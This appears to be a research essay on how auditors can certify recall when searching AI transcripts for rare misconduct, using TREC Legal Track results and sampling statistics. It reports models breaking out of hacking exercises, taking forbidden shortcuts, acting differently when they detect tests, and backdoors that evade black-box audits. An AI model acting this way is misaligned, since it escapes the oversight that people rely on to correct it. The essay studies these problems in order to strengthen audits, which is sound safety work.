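Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof about flagged labels has the same structure. Random sampling solved the problem they identified by including unflagged transcripts, but it cannot include transcripts that do not exist yet.

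The conclusion follows from the premises, but the two records may rarely match in practice. A model with a hidden objective might act on it somewhere in millions of conversations, where a search could find it. The records still match if the model is waiting for an opportunity that has not come up, or if its misconduct looks innocent in the transcripts. For example, when a model does poor safety research, its actions may not reveal whether it failed on purpose.

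Seth and Sankarapu restrict their argument to claims of absence with severe consequences. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence about bias and robustness, and as proof that a model has a capability. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. By this standard, a developer can have solid grounds for certifying 80% recall over last month's transcripts, but the further claim that the model is therefore safe would be fragile.

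Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also argue against audits in which the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Auditors have far too many possible inputs to try, so they choose some by rules of thumb and can miss a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that only a particular input triggers. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. Casper and colleagues conclude that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system audited this way without further assumptions.

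A recall guarantee avoids this objection only because it is limited to the corpus the auditors sampled. Auditors who draw transcripts at random know how their sample relates to that corpus, but to extend the result to future conversations, they have to assume that those will resemble the old ones.

### A corpus without an end

In a lawsuit, the relevant documents exist before the search starts, and the collection is fixed once the lawyers agree on whose files to include. But a model can keep producing transcripts for as long as someone runs it, so auditors have to choose a finite set, such as September's logs, and their guarantee covers only that set.

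Suppose auditors read all 100,000 transcripts in a corpus and correctly find no misbehaviour. Recall is undefined, but they know that the corpus contains no instances. If they treat the transcripts as independent draws from the same conditions as future use, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour of about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. The next ten million conversations could therefore be expected to contain up to 300 instances. If the model, its users or its tools change, the bound no longer applies.

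Tests of one OpenAI model gave very different results in different settings. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in the infrastructure surrounding the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark. Astra never attacked the shortcut, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. After the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

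An auditor who knew everything about the first exercise would have found no attacks and could not have predicted the 60 attacks. OpenAI cautions that the count of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

### Models that recognise a test

Many of the transcripts a developer can search come from tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, those transcripts are a poor sample of its behaviour in real use, no matter how completely auditors search them.

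Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as one or the other. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

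Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong user peralice, describes a small experiment in which a newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after a line was added to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

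Developers and evaluators now report models' awareness of being tested and sometimes discount their own results because of it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests from its Claude Haiku 4.5 system card for a similar reason (quoted in Willison, 2025).

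Deleting the transcripts in which a model mentions a test would not solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking a model afterwards whether it was in a test does not reveal whether it had noticed at the time. Anthropic has tried to measure silent awareness from Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge connected silent awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

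A model may behave better because it thinks someone is grading it, or worse because it thinks nothing around it is real, so it is hard to guess which way test results are biased. UK AISI could not tell how far Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation had influenced its attacks. It added that other developers' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated in earlier incidents, as Mythos 5 did before it uploaded a malicious package. Auditors therefore cannot correct test results by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

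### Real use as the population

Auditors can avoid much of this by sampling logs of real use. The logs for a given month are finite and fixed, like a litigation archive, and they record the conduct that affected people, which is what many audit questions are about. A developer that wants to know whether its model sent false tips to other police forces, and whom it must notify, needs high recall over its logs but doesn't need a theory of what the model would do elsewhere.

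*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends testing outputs, arguing that auditors should have at least black-box access because querying a system gives concrete evidence of how it behaves in practice, whatever its inner workings. That evidence covers the queries the auditor tries, and it extends to ordinary use only if those queries resemble what users send.

Williams and colleagues tried to make test conversations resemble deployment. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after the model's release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

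When a rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that also had a conventional test built from difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the test. But for GPT-5.4, the replay predicted the rates no better overall than assuming that each would stay the same as for the previous model.

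The replay's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

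This result weakens the claim that old transcripts are useless once conditions change. A strict guarantee lapses, but rates carried over fairly well between similar models with similar users. Williams and colleagues say that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Rates also varied within a single release, often by more than between one release and the next, although product updates may explain part of that variation. A guarantee for September may therefore be a poor predictor of October's rates, even if the model stays the same.

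Developers usually cannot share private conversations with outsiders. Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

Replay has little chance of catching a very rare failure. If a catastrophe happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

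### Forecasting behaviour that has not yet appeared

Another line of research tries to estimate the rate of such failures before anyone sees one. A model's answers vary, so a query that produces a safe answer on the first attempt may produce a harmful one on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. Even tiny values of p matter at scale. If a million queries each have a p of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

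The method measures p for each query in a small test set, converts it to a score and looks at the ten highest scores:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) suggests that, among the highest scores,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. In effect, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is two-thirds.

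| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, some with only 100 queries, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

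They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under thousands of system prompts. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average. It was off by 14 points in the cases that matter most to an auditor, where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not.

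These forecasts are useful, but they assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. The method also works only if the sample contains warning signs. If a secret password makes a model misbehave every time and no other query makes misbehavior more likely, the ten highest scores from a sample without the password cannot be used to predict the misbehavior.

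More recent methods estimate the probability of a rare event directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a second, less safe model and corrects for the difference. Suppose a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the original model and a 1% chance under the second. A thousand samples from the second model will contain about ten harmful answers. Each counts as one ten-thousandth of a case, so together they make one thousandth of a case in a thousand samples, or one in a million. The second model must produce the same kinds of harmful answers as the original, or the estimate will miss some of them.

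*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second model by sampling only from the original one and repeatedly shifting effort towards half-finished answers that seem more likely to turn harmful. All these methods still need someone to name the harmful event and supply the queries.

### Whether internals escape the problem

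Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which includes a model's weights and activations. In their example, an auditor suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. Reading outputs can reveal examples of pandering, but a lack of examples is weak evidence that it never happens. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, the auditor would have better evidence that the model was not adjusting its answers to those views.

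This kind of access undermines the premise that a concealing model and an honest one leave the same record, because two models can write identical text while their activations differ. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to activations, caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

But the 95% to 99% is itself a recall figure, measured on the scenarios the researchers tested. It does not automatically apply to a new corpus or to a kind of deception absent from those scenarios. SAE features have the same limitation, because an SAE may not form a feature for behaviour missing from its training corpus. If auditors report that a "deception" feature stayed inactive across a million transcripts, their finding covers only those transcripts.

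Weights are different because they are finite and stay the same in tests and in use. An auditor who understood the computation they perform could predict the model's behaviour for whole classes of inputs, including inputs nobody had tried. Casper and colleagues cite thorough analyses of this kind for networks doing simple tasks, and describe scaling up these analyses as an open challenge.

Auditors can also intervene on a model instead of waiting for the right transcript. They can disturb its activations to provoke failures that are hard to trigger with text, or retrain it briefly to see whether a dangerous ability returns. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. If this worked on models that had learned to behave differently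 in tests on their own, test transcripts would better represent real use.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that evidence from a model's internals could be as fragile as evidence from its behaviour. A probe can give the same result every time without detecting whatever causes the behaviour, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. They therefore propose that an independent verifier reproduce three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that alters internal components to see whether the behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They consider the first two feasible today for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest models. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims. A recall guarantee for a named set of logs would be one such claim.

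## Can a search system tell how much it has missed? Findings of the TREC Legal Track

A developer could avoid most of the labelling needed to state its recall over a set of logs if its search software could estimate that recall. The TREC Legal Track, which ran from 2006 to 2011, tested whether search systems could do this with legal documents. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which research teams search the same collection and the organisers score the results. Volunteer lawyers and computer scientists ran the Legal Track. Six teams took part in 2006 and 17 in 2010, many of them from companies that sold e-discovery services.

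### An imaginary lawsuit over real documents

The track used two collections. According to Oard and colleagues, the first held almost seven million documents that tobacco companies had released under a legal settlement with US states. These were scanned pages, and the software that turned them into text made many errors. In 2009 the organisers added emails from about 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company.

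Lawyers wrote complaints for imaginary lawsuits to give the searches a purpose. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008) describes three that members of the Sedona Conference, a nonprofit group of lawyers, wrote for that year's track. In one, shareholders sued a fictional tobacco company over its "We're Smokin'" campaign. Each complaint came with several requests for documents, and each request was a separate search topic.

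From 2008, the track's Interactive task gave every topic a Topic Authority, a practising lawyer who played the senior attorney in the case and had the final say on which documents were relevant. The Topic Authority supplied the fixed definition of relevance that recall requires. Teams could question the Topic Authority for up to ten hours. Each team then submitted a "run", a list that classed every item in the collection as relevant or not.

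Judges followed the track with interest. In his 2008 *Victor Stanley* opinion, Judge Grimm expected the track to identify reliable search methods, and wrote that a party could argue its search was reasonable because it had followed the track's recommendations.

### What a negotiated search missed

In the early years, the organisers compared automatic systems with a Boolean query, which combines search words with operators such as AND and OR. Two lawyers, playing the defendant and the plaintiff, negotiated a query for each topic. One topic asked for scientific studies of the health effects of indoor air quality. The defendant proposed a search for documents in which "health effect" came within ten words of "air quality", and the plaintiff wanted a much broader query. They settled on a search for documents that mentioned science, studies or research and had "air quality" within 15 words of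 "health".

In 2007, these negotiated queries found an estimated 22% of the relevant documents on average. The organisers pooled every document that any team had submitted, about 300,000 per topic, and had people with legal training label a sample. The estimate left out relevant documents outside the pool, so the true figure could only be lower. Blair and Maron had measured a similar figure, 20%, two decades earlier, although this time the two sides had agreed on the search terms.

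Automatic ranking did no better that year. When each system returned as many documents as the Boolean query had, none had higher average recall. The systems did better in 2008, on broader topics, when seven of ten teams had at least one run that beat the Boolean queries on recall at equal length. But the organisers also asked each team to choose its own cutoff, and scored the result by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Only five of the ten teams beat the Boolean queries on that measure, because some teams' systems ranked documents well but the teams chose poor cutoffs.

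The 2008 Interactive task included a topic on the marketing of cigarettes in shops. Four teams searched for an estimated 787,000 relevant documents. One found 62% of them and the other three found less than 20% each. Precision was between 71% and 81% for all four, so a lawyer reading any team's output would have seen mostly relevant documents and could not have told which team had missed the most.

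The best team had also spent the most time with the Topic Authority, 485 minutes, but later results did not establish that such time improves a search. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) compared the F1 scores of 22 runs with measures of the teams' effort. F1 had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of documents the team had read, 0.20 with time spent with the Topic Authority, and 0.08 with total hours of preparation. Neither of the correlations with time was statistically significant. An auditor's record of hours worked is therefore weak evidence that a search was complete.

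### Sampling what no team selected

The organisers of the Interactive task needed to estimate recall for several teams from one sample small enough to review. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) explains that they divided the collection into strata according to which teams had selected each message. With five teams, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible strata: one for messages that all five selected, one for messages that none selected, and 30 for messages on which the teams disagreed.

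The organisers drew a random sample from each stratum, sampling more densely where at least one team had selected the messages. As in the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, each relevant message in a sample stood for a number of others in its stratum. This uses labels more efficiently than a random sample of the whole collection, because most strata are small and likely to contain relevant messages. The exception is the enormous stratum of messages that no team selected, almost none of which are relevant.

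Topic 201 concerned commodity deals known as "prepay transactions". Four teams searched for them, which made 16 strata. The table shows four of these.

| Who selected the messages | Messages | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Messages that each sampled one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four teams | 101 | 16 | 15 | 6 |
| Only the University of Waterloo | 479 | 77 | 64 | 6 |
| Only Clearwell Systems | 2,657 | 331 | 3 | 8 |
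| No team | 562,971 | 1,927 | 1 | 292 |

After the labels were corrected, the sample from the last stratum contained only one relevant message. That message represented about 292 relevant messages, nearly a fifth of the estimated total of 1,524.

Waterloo had the best run on this topic, with an estimated recall of 77.8%. If the random draw had missed that one message, the estimate would have been about 96%. Drawing a second relevant message would have lowered it to about 65%. The official 95% interval therefore ran from 48.2% to 100%. The interval for Waterloo's precision was much narrower, from 87% to 96%, because precision depends only on the messages the team selected, and the organisers had sampled those densely.

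A sample with no relevant messages can be more misleading than a sample with one. On Topic 203, about Enron's financial forecasts, the organisers found nothing relevant among 2,141 readable messages sampled from the stratum that no team had selected. They estimated a total of 1,685 relevant messages, with an interval of only 1,550 to 1,820, and put the best team's recall at 86.5%, with an interval of 76.5% to 96.4%. But given that sample, the stratum could still hold about 780 relevant messages at 95% confidence. If it held that many, the team's recall would have been about 59%, far below the official lower limit. Webber criticised the normal approximation for this kind of false precision.

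Of the 24 runs in 2009, five reached an estimated recall of 70%, and four of those also reached 70% precision. ZL Technologies entered Topic 203 twice to test the common shortcut of searching only selected employees' mailboxes. It found 17.5% of the relevant messages when it searched the full collection, but only 2.9% when it used the shortcut.

In 2010, three of 22 runs reached 70%. The topic with the fewest relevant messages that year covered responses to oil and gas spills. The six teams left 450,575 messages unselected, and a sample of 3,800 of these contained three relevant ones. Scaled up, those three represented about 356 of the estimated 575 relevant messages in the collection. Even with thousands of labels for this topic, the best team's estimated recall of 20% had an interval from 6% to 34%.

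### When systems predicted their own recall

The 2010 Learning task tested self-estimates directly. For each of eight topics, each team received between 355 and 1,839 labelled examples and had to estimate the probability that each of the 685,592 documents in the Enron collection was relevant.

Such probabilities imply a prediction of recall at any cutoff. If a system gives document i the probability pᵢ, the number of relevant documents it expects in any group is the sum of their probabilities. Its predicted recall for the top k documents out of N is therefore

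(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).

This is difficult because there are so many documents below the cutoff that tiny errors in their probabilities add up to a large one. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, the search found 160 instances and missed 40 among the 99,000 transcripts it didn't flag, so the correct average probability for an unflagged transcript is 0.04%.

| Average probability the system gives an unflagged transcript | Instances it expects to have missed | Recall it predicts |
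|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 94% |
| 0.04% (correct) | 40 | 80% |
| 0.2% | 198 | 45% |

All three systems could rank the transcripts identically. Nobody could tell which average was right by reading a few hundred unflagged transcripts, because in each case most samples of that size would contain no instance.

Eight teams submitted 20 runs. The organisers estimated actual recall from a stratified sample of about 2,700 documents per topic, each labelled by three reviewers. The table shows results for four runs at two cutoffs, averaged over the eight topics.

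| Run | Top 20,000: predicted | Top 20,000: actual | Top 100,000: predicted | Top 100,000: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democritus University of Thrace | 86.5% | 29.9% | 88.1% | 61.8% |
| Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb | 8.0% | 42.5% | 28.5% | 62.5% |
| Xerox | 51.7% | 49.8% | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Open Text | 38.6% | 38.2% | 83.6% | 66.2% |

A lawyer who relied on the first run's prediction would have stopped with less than a third of the relevant documents, believing the search had found almost seven-eighths. The second run's prediction would have made a fairly good search look like a failure. Open Text's prediction was almost perfect at 20,000 documents but 17 percentage points too high at 100,000, so accuracy at one cutoff did not guarantee accuracy at another.

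The errors also went in both directions, so a user could not have corrected for a consistent bias. At the smaller cutoff, 13 of the 20 runs overestimated recall and seven underestimated it. Six of the 20 runs were off by more than a factor of two. The Thrace team submitted the same ranking three times with different probabilities, which gave predicted recalls of 86.5%, 69.5% and 43.0%. The actual recall was 29.9% each time.

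Wrong estimates lowered F1 even for teams that ranked documents well. The organisers compared the best F1 each run could have achieved at any cutoff with the F1 it achieved when its own probabilities set the cutoff. For the Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb run in the table, the averages were 35.0% and 7.7%. Its ranking was among the better ones, but a user who relied on its probabilities would have stopped in the wrong place.

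Cormack and colleagues treated these predictions as a measure of how well systems could help users decide when to stop, and concluded that "present systems seem particularly poor at that important task". They named Xerox as one of the very few systems that consistently did fairly well.

The Xerox result shows that good self-estimates are possible, but it is less reassuring for a single audit because the published predictions are averages over eight topics, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel. The same run's actual recall at 20,000 documents ranged from 16% on one topic to 88% on another. The actual figures are also uncertain. For one topic, the organisers could only say that the collection held between 479 and 4,608 relevant documents.

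In the track's final year, teams again had to estimate a probability for every document, this time for three topics (Grossman, Cormack and colleagues, 2011, *Overview of the TREC 2011 Legal Track*). Each team could ask a Topic Authority to rule on up to 1,000 documents per topic, instead of receiving a fixed set of examples. The organisers planned a 2012 round using emails from a liquidated company, but according to TREC, they could not prepare the topics and reference labels in time.

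### Knowing when to stop

TREC returned to the problem in 2015 with the Total Recall Track, for methods that try to find nearly every relevant document. A web server stood in for the human reviewer. A system submitted documents one at a time, and the server immediately revealed whether each was relevant, so the system could learn from every label. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2016) describes a new requirement in the second year that each team "call its shot" by declaring, during the search, when it would recommend stopping because further effort would be disproportionate.

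The organisers supplied a baseline program with a simple rule. It called its shot when

n > 0.5m + 1,000,

where m is the number of relevant documents found so far and n the number of irrelevant ones reviewed. After finding 2,000 relevant documents, for instance, it would stop once it had also gone through more than 2,000 irrelevant ones.

This rule worked well on 34 topics in a collection of 290,000 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. The baseline's average recall was 94.5% when it stopped. Two commercial teams that combined software with human judgement stopped at about 74%, and four automatic runs from one university group stopped at between 23% and 78%. Most runs, including the baseline, had lower recall when measured against other assessors' labels.

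These results are much better than the 2010 results, but the task was different. A system in the Total Recall Track received a correct label for every document it submitted, whereas systems in the Learning task had only their initial examples. Total Recall systems also had to choose when to stop, but did not have to report the recall they had reached. The baseline stopped at 94.5% recall on average, but its stopping rule does not estimate recall, so it would not have flagged a topic where it stopped at 60%.

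Performance also varied between collections. A run labelled "uw.knee", apparently named after Cormack and Grossman's knee rule, signalled that it could stop at 95% recall on the Florida emails and 99% on 2.1 million emails from the Illinois governor's office, but at 80% on a collection of tweets. A user who had seen only the email results would have had no reason to expect the lower recall on tweets.

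The answer keys also make it difficult to use such results to predict the recall of a model audit. The organisers built the key for both email collections by combining interactive searching with machine learning, so relevant documents that these methods overlooked could not count as misses. Grossman and colleagues acknowledge the concern that this could favour systems that use similar methods. They consider a large bias unlikely because results were similar on the tweets, which other people had labelled independently. This argument is fairly persuasive for familiar topics such as the 2000 election recount, but less so for misconduct that nobody has thought to describe, which the people who build an answer key might also overlook.

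The baseline's stopping rule would also work poorly for rare behaviour. A search that had found four break-ins would stop after just over 1,000 irrelevant transcripts, whether the corpus held 100,000 transcripts or 481 million.

### Completeness estimates from concept tools

A concept-discovery tool could estimate its own completeness in several ways. It could convert the scores of SAE features into probabilities and add them up, which would repeat the Learning task's method and its problem with the tail. A clustering tool could report that every transcript belongs to a cluster, but this would be true even if many instances sat unnoticed in clusters with harmless titles. An SAE's makers could cite its low reconstruction loss, which a rare behaviour hardly affects. Auditors could also ask a language model to estimate what share of the instances it has found.

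The Legal Track offers a way to test all of these. The tool's makers would record its prediction before anyone saw the labels, then compare it with an estimate from a random sample that includes transcripts the tool did not select. They would need to repeat this for many behaviours and at several cutoffs, and publish the separate results along with the average. This might give the tool a track record like the one Xerox began to build in 2010.

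Even with such a record, a new audit would still need sampling. Suppose a tool predicts that only ten instances remain among the 99,000 unflagged transcripts, but there are really 40. A random sample of 3,000 that contained no instances would do little to distinguish the two cases, because that result is only about two and a half times as likely with ten misses as with 40. A sample large enough to verify the prediction would also be large enough to support a recall guarantee without the prediction.

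Auditors can still use an unverified prediction to decide when a search is ready for certification. Bagdouri and colleagues recommend biased progress estimates for the same purpose. In either case, an error would waste labels or time but could not invalidate the certificate.

A tool's estimate of its own completeness may also be wrong because its concept differs from the auditors' definition. In 2010, one topic was a request for everything about oil and gas drilling. The Topic Authority interpreted this broadly, and none of the five teams found more than a quarter of the relevant messages. One run had a precision of 87% and a recall of under 3%. If that team had searched for a narrower idea of drilling, it could have found every message that fitted its idea and still have missed nearly everything the Topic Authority wanted. Similarly, a tool may find every transcript that activates its "deception"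 feature and still miss kinds of deception that don't activate it.

Concept tools could help more reliably by helping to define the strata. Auditors could run a keyword scan, an SAE search and a language-model reviewer over the same corpus, then divide the transcripts into eight strata by which methods flagged them. If they sampled the smaller strata densely, an instance that only the SAE search flagged would lie in a small stratum where each sampled transcript might represent six or eight others instead of hundreds. If a fifth team on Topic 201 had selected the kind of message that the other four missed, the recall estimates would have depended much less on whether one such message happened to be sampled.

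The stratum that no method flagged would still limit the recall the auditors could guarantee. Even if the organisers had found nothing relevant in the 1,927 messages they sampled from that stratum on Topic 201, the 95% upper confidence bound for the stratum would have been about 875 relevant messages, more than half the number they estimated for the whole collection.

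## What a recall guarantee costs when the behaviour is rare

The rarer a behaviour is, the more unflagged transcripts auditors have to read to guarantee recall. A hypothetical audit shows how fast this number grows and which shortcuts reduce it.

### One audit in numbers

A developer holds 1,000,000 transcripts. A concept tool flags 20,000 of them. Reviewers read all the flagged transcripts and confirm 900 instances of the behaviour. The auditors then label a random sample of the 980,000 unflagged transcripts. The table gives the exact hypergeometric bounds at 95% confidence, with rounded sample sizes.

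| Unflagged transcripts labelled | Instances among them | Most misses the pool could hold | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 976 | 48% |
| 12,900 | 0 | 225 | 80% |
| 12,900 | 1 | 358 | 71% |
| 12,900 | 2 | 475 | 65% |
| 28,600 | 0 | 100 | 90% |

After 3,000 clean labels, the pool could still hold more instances than the 900 the search found. To certify 80% recall, the auditors have to show that the search missed at most 225, because 900 out of 1,125 is 80%. At five minutes per transcript, 12,900 labels would take one person more than 1,000 hours. Records of long agent runs could take far longer to read. According to Anthropic, the runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

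The auditors should also expect to find some instances in the sample. If the search missed 100 instances, its true recall is 90%, but a sample of 12,900 would contain none of them only 27% of the time. The chance of finding none exceeds 50% only if the search missed 52 instances or fewer, which means a true recall of at least 94.5%.

If auditors draw a larger sample, with about 20,400 labels, they can certify 80% recall even if the sample contains one instance. For a search that missed 50 instances, this raises the chance of passing from 52% to 72%. They have to choose the larger sample before they see any labels, because extending a sample after finding an instance would be a second test.

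### Why clever selection cannot avoid the cost

In 2026, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that no way of choosing transcripts avoids having to read on the order of 12,900 of them in the hope of finding nothing, even when a concept tool has already scored them all.

Suppose auditors want to rule out m or more misses among N unflagged items. Let δ be the highest chance they accept of ruling them out wrongly, and β the highest chance they accept of failing to rule them out when the search has missed nothing. In the case where it has missed nothing, any such audit must label on average at least

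(1 − β − δ) × N/m

unflagged items. This holds even if the auditors also label the whole flagged set, choose each item in light of earlier labels and let those labels determine when they stop, provided they fixed their rules in advance.

The proof compares a pool that contains no instances with one that is identical except that m randomly chosen items are instances. Until the auditors read one of those m items, they see the same labels in both pools, so they make the same choices and reach the same verdict. If they read T items, the chance of reading any of the m instances is at most T × m/N. Auditors who read far fewer than N/m items would therefore usually pass both pools, and passing the second is an error.

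In the worked audit, N is 980,000 and m is 226, so N/m is about 4,300. With δ at 5% and β at zero, the formula gives a minimum of 4,100 labels, about a third of what the random sample takes. That gap comes from approximations in the proof and does not show that fewer labels would be enough. If auditors read a fixed number of transcripts and always pass an empty pool, their chance of overlooking 226 randomly placed instances depends only on how many transcripts they read. No selection rule can keep that chance to 5% with fewer than about 12,900 transcripts.

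Concept scores do not help here because the guarantee has to hold wherever the misses lie, including among transcripts that score zero.

### How rarity raises the cost

For a clean sample at 95% confidence, a simple approximation gives the number of labels:

labels ≈ 3 × U × R ÷ (F × (1 − R)),

where U is the number of unflagged transcripts, F the number of confirmed instances and R the recall to certify. At 80% recall this is 12 × U/F. The cost therefore depends on how rare the confirmed instances are, and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. If both the corpus and the number of instances grow tenfold, the auditors need about as many labels as before.

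The next table varies only the number of instances that reviewers confirm. The corpus stays at 1,000,000 transcripts, with 20,000 flagged, and all the samples are clean.

| Instances confirmed | Misses allowed at 80% recall | Labels needed | Share of the unflagged pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 2,250 | 1,300 | 0.1% |
| 1,800 | 450 | 6,500 | 0.7% |
| 900 | 225 | 12,900 | 1.3% |
| 90 | 22 | 120,000 | 12% |
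| 9 | 2 | 619,000 | 63% |

With nine instances, the auditors would have to read most of the corpus. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was in this position, since its four incidents comprised only seven runs. To certify 80% recall, the company could have missed one run but would have had to show that it hadn't missed two. It could have shown this if it had labelled a random sample of 78% of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside, or about 366 million, and found no more such runs.

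A developer can still make a useful statement about such rare conduct by reporting an upper limit on the number of misses, without converting it to recall. If a sample of 12,900 of the 980,000 unflagged transcripts contains no break-ins, it supports the claim that at most about 225 of the unflagged transcripts contain one. That limit is the same whether the search found 900 break-ins or none, but few people would find a limit of 225 missed break-ins reassuring.

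### Where a concept tool saves labels

A concept tool reduces the number of labels needed by finding more real instances. If 1,800 of the 20,000 flagged transcripts are real instances, rather than 900, the auditors can tolerate 450 misses and need only about 6,500 labels. The additional instances must meet the same definition as the first 900. If a developer reached 1,800 by counting milder conduct, it would need fewer labels, but the guarantee would apply to a different behaviour.

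The saving in review work is smaller if the tool finds more instances by flagging more transcripts. Suppose it has to flag 40,000 transcripts to reach 1,800 instances. The certification sample shrinks by about 6,500, but reviewers have 20,000 more flagged transcripts to read. Finding 900 additional instances may justify the extra reading, but the audit takes more work overall.

Auditors could also label fewer transcripts by showing that part of the pool cannot contain the behaviour. If network records proved that 880,000 of the unflagged transcripts came from machines with no outside connection, those transcripts could not contain a break-in, and certifying 80% recall would take about 1,300 labels from the remaining 100,000. The evidence must be correct and independent of the search. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration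 had left access open. Auditors who excluded transcripts based on that statement would have excluded every incident.

### Sampling by concept score

Auditors might instead read more of the unflagged transcripts that came close to being flagged. Suppose the concept tool gives moderately high scores to 80,000 unflagged transcripts and low scores to the other 900,000. The table compares three ways to draw 12,900 of these transcripts, assuming that none is an instance of the behaviour.

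| How the auditors draw the sample | Most misses the pool could hold | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | 225 | 80% |
| Half from the 80,000 high scorers, half from the rest | 416 | 68% |
| 90% from the high scorers, 10% from the rest | about 2,090 | 30% |

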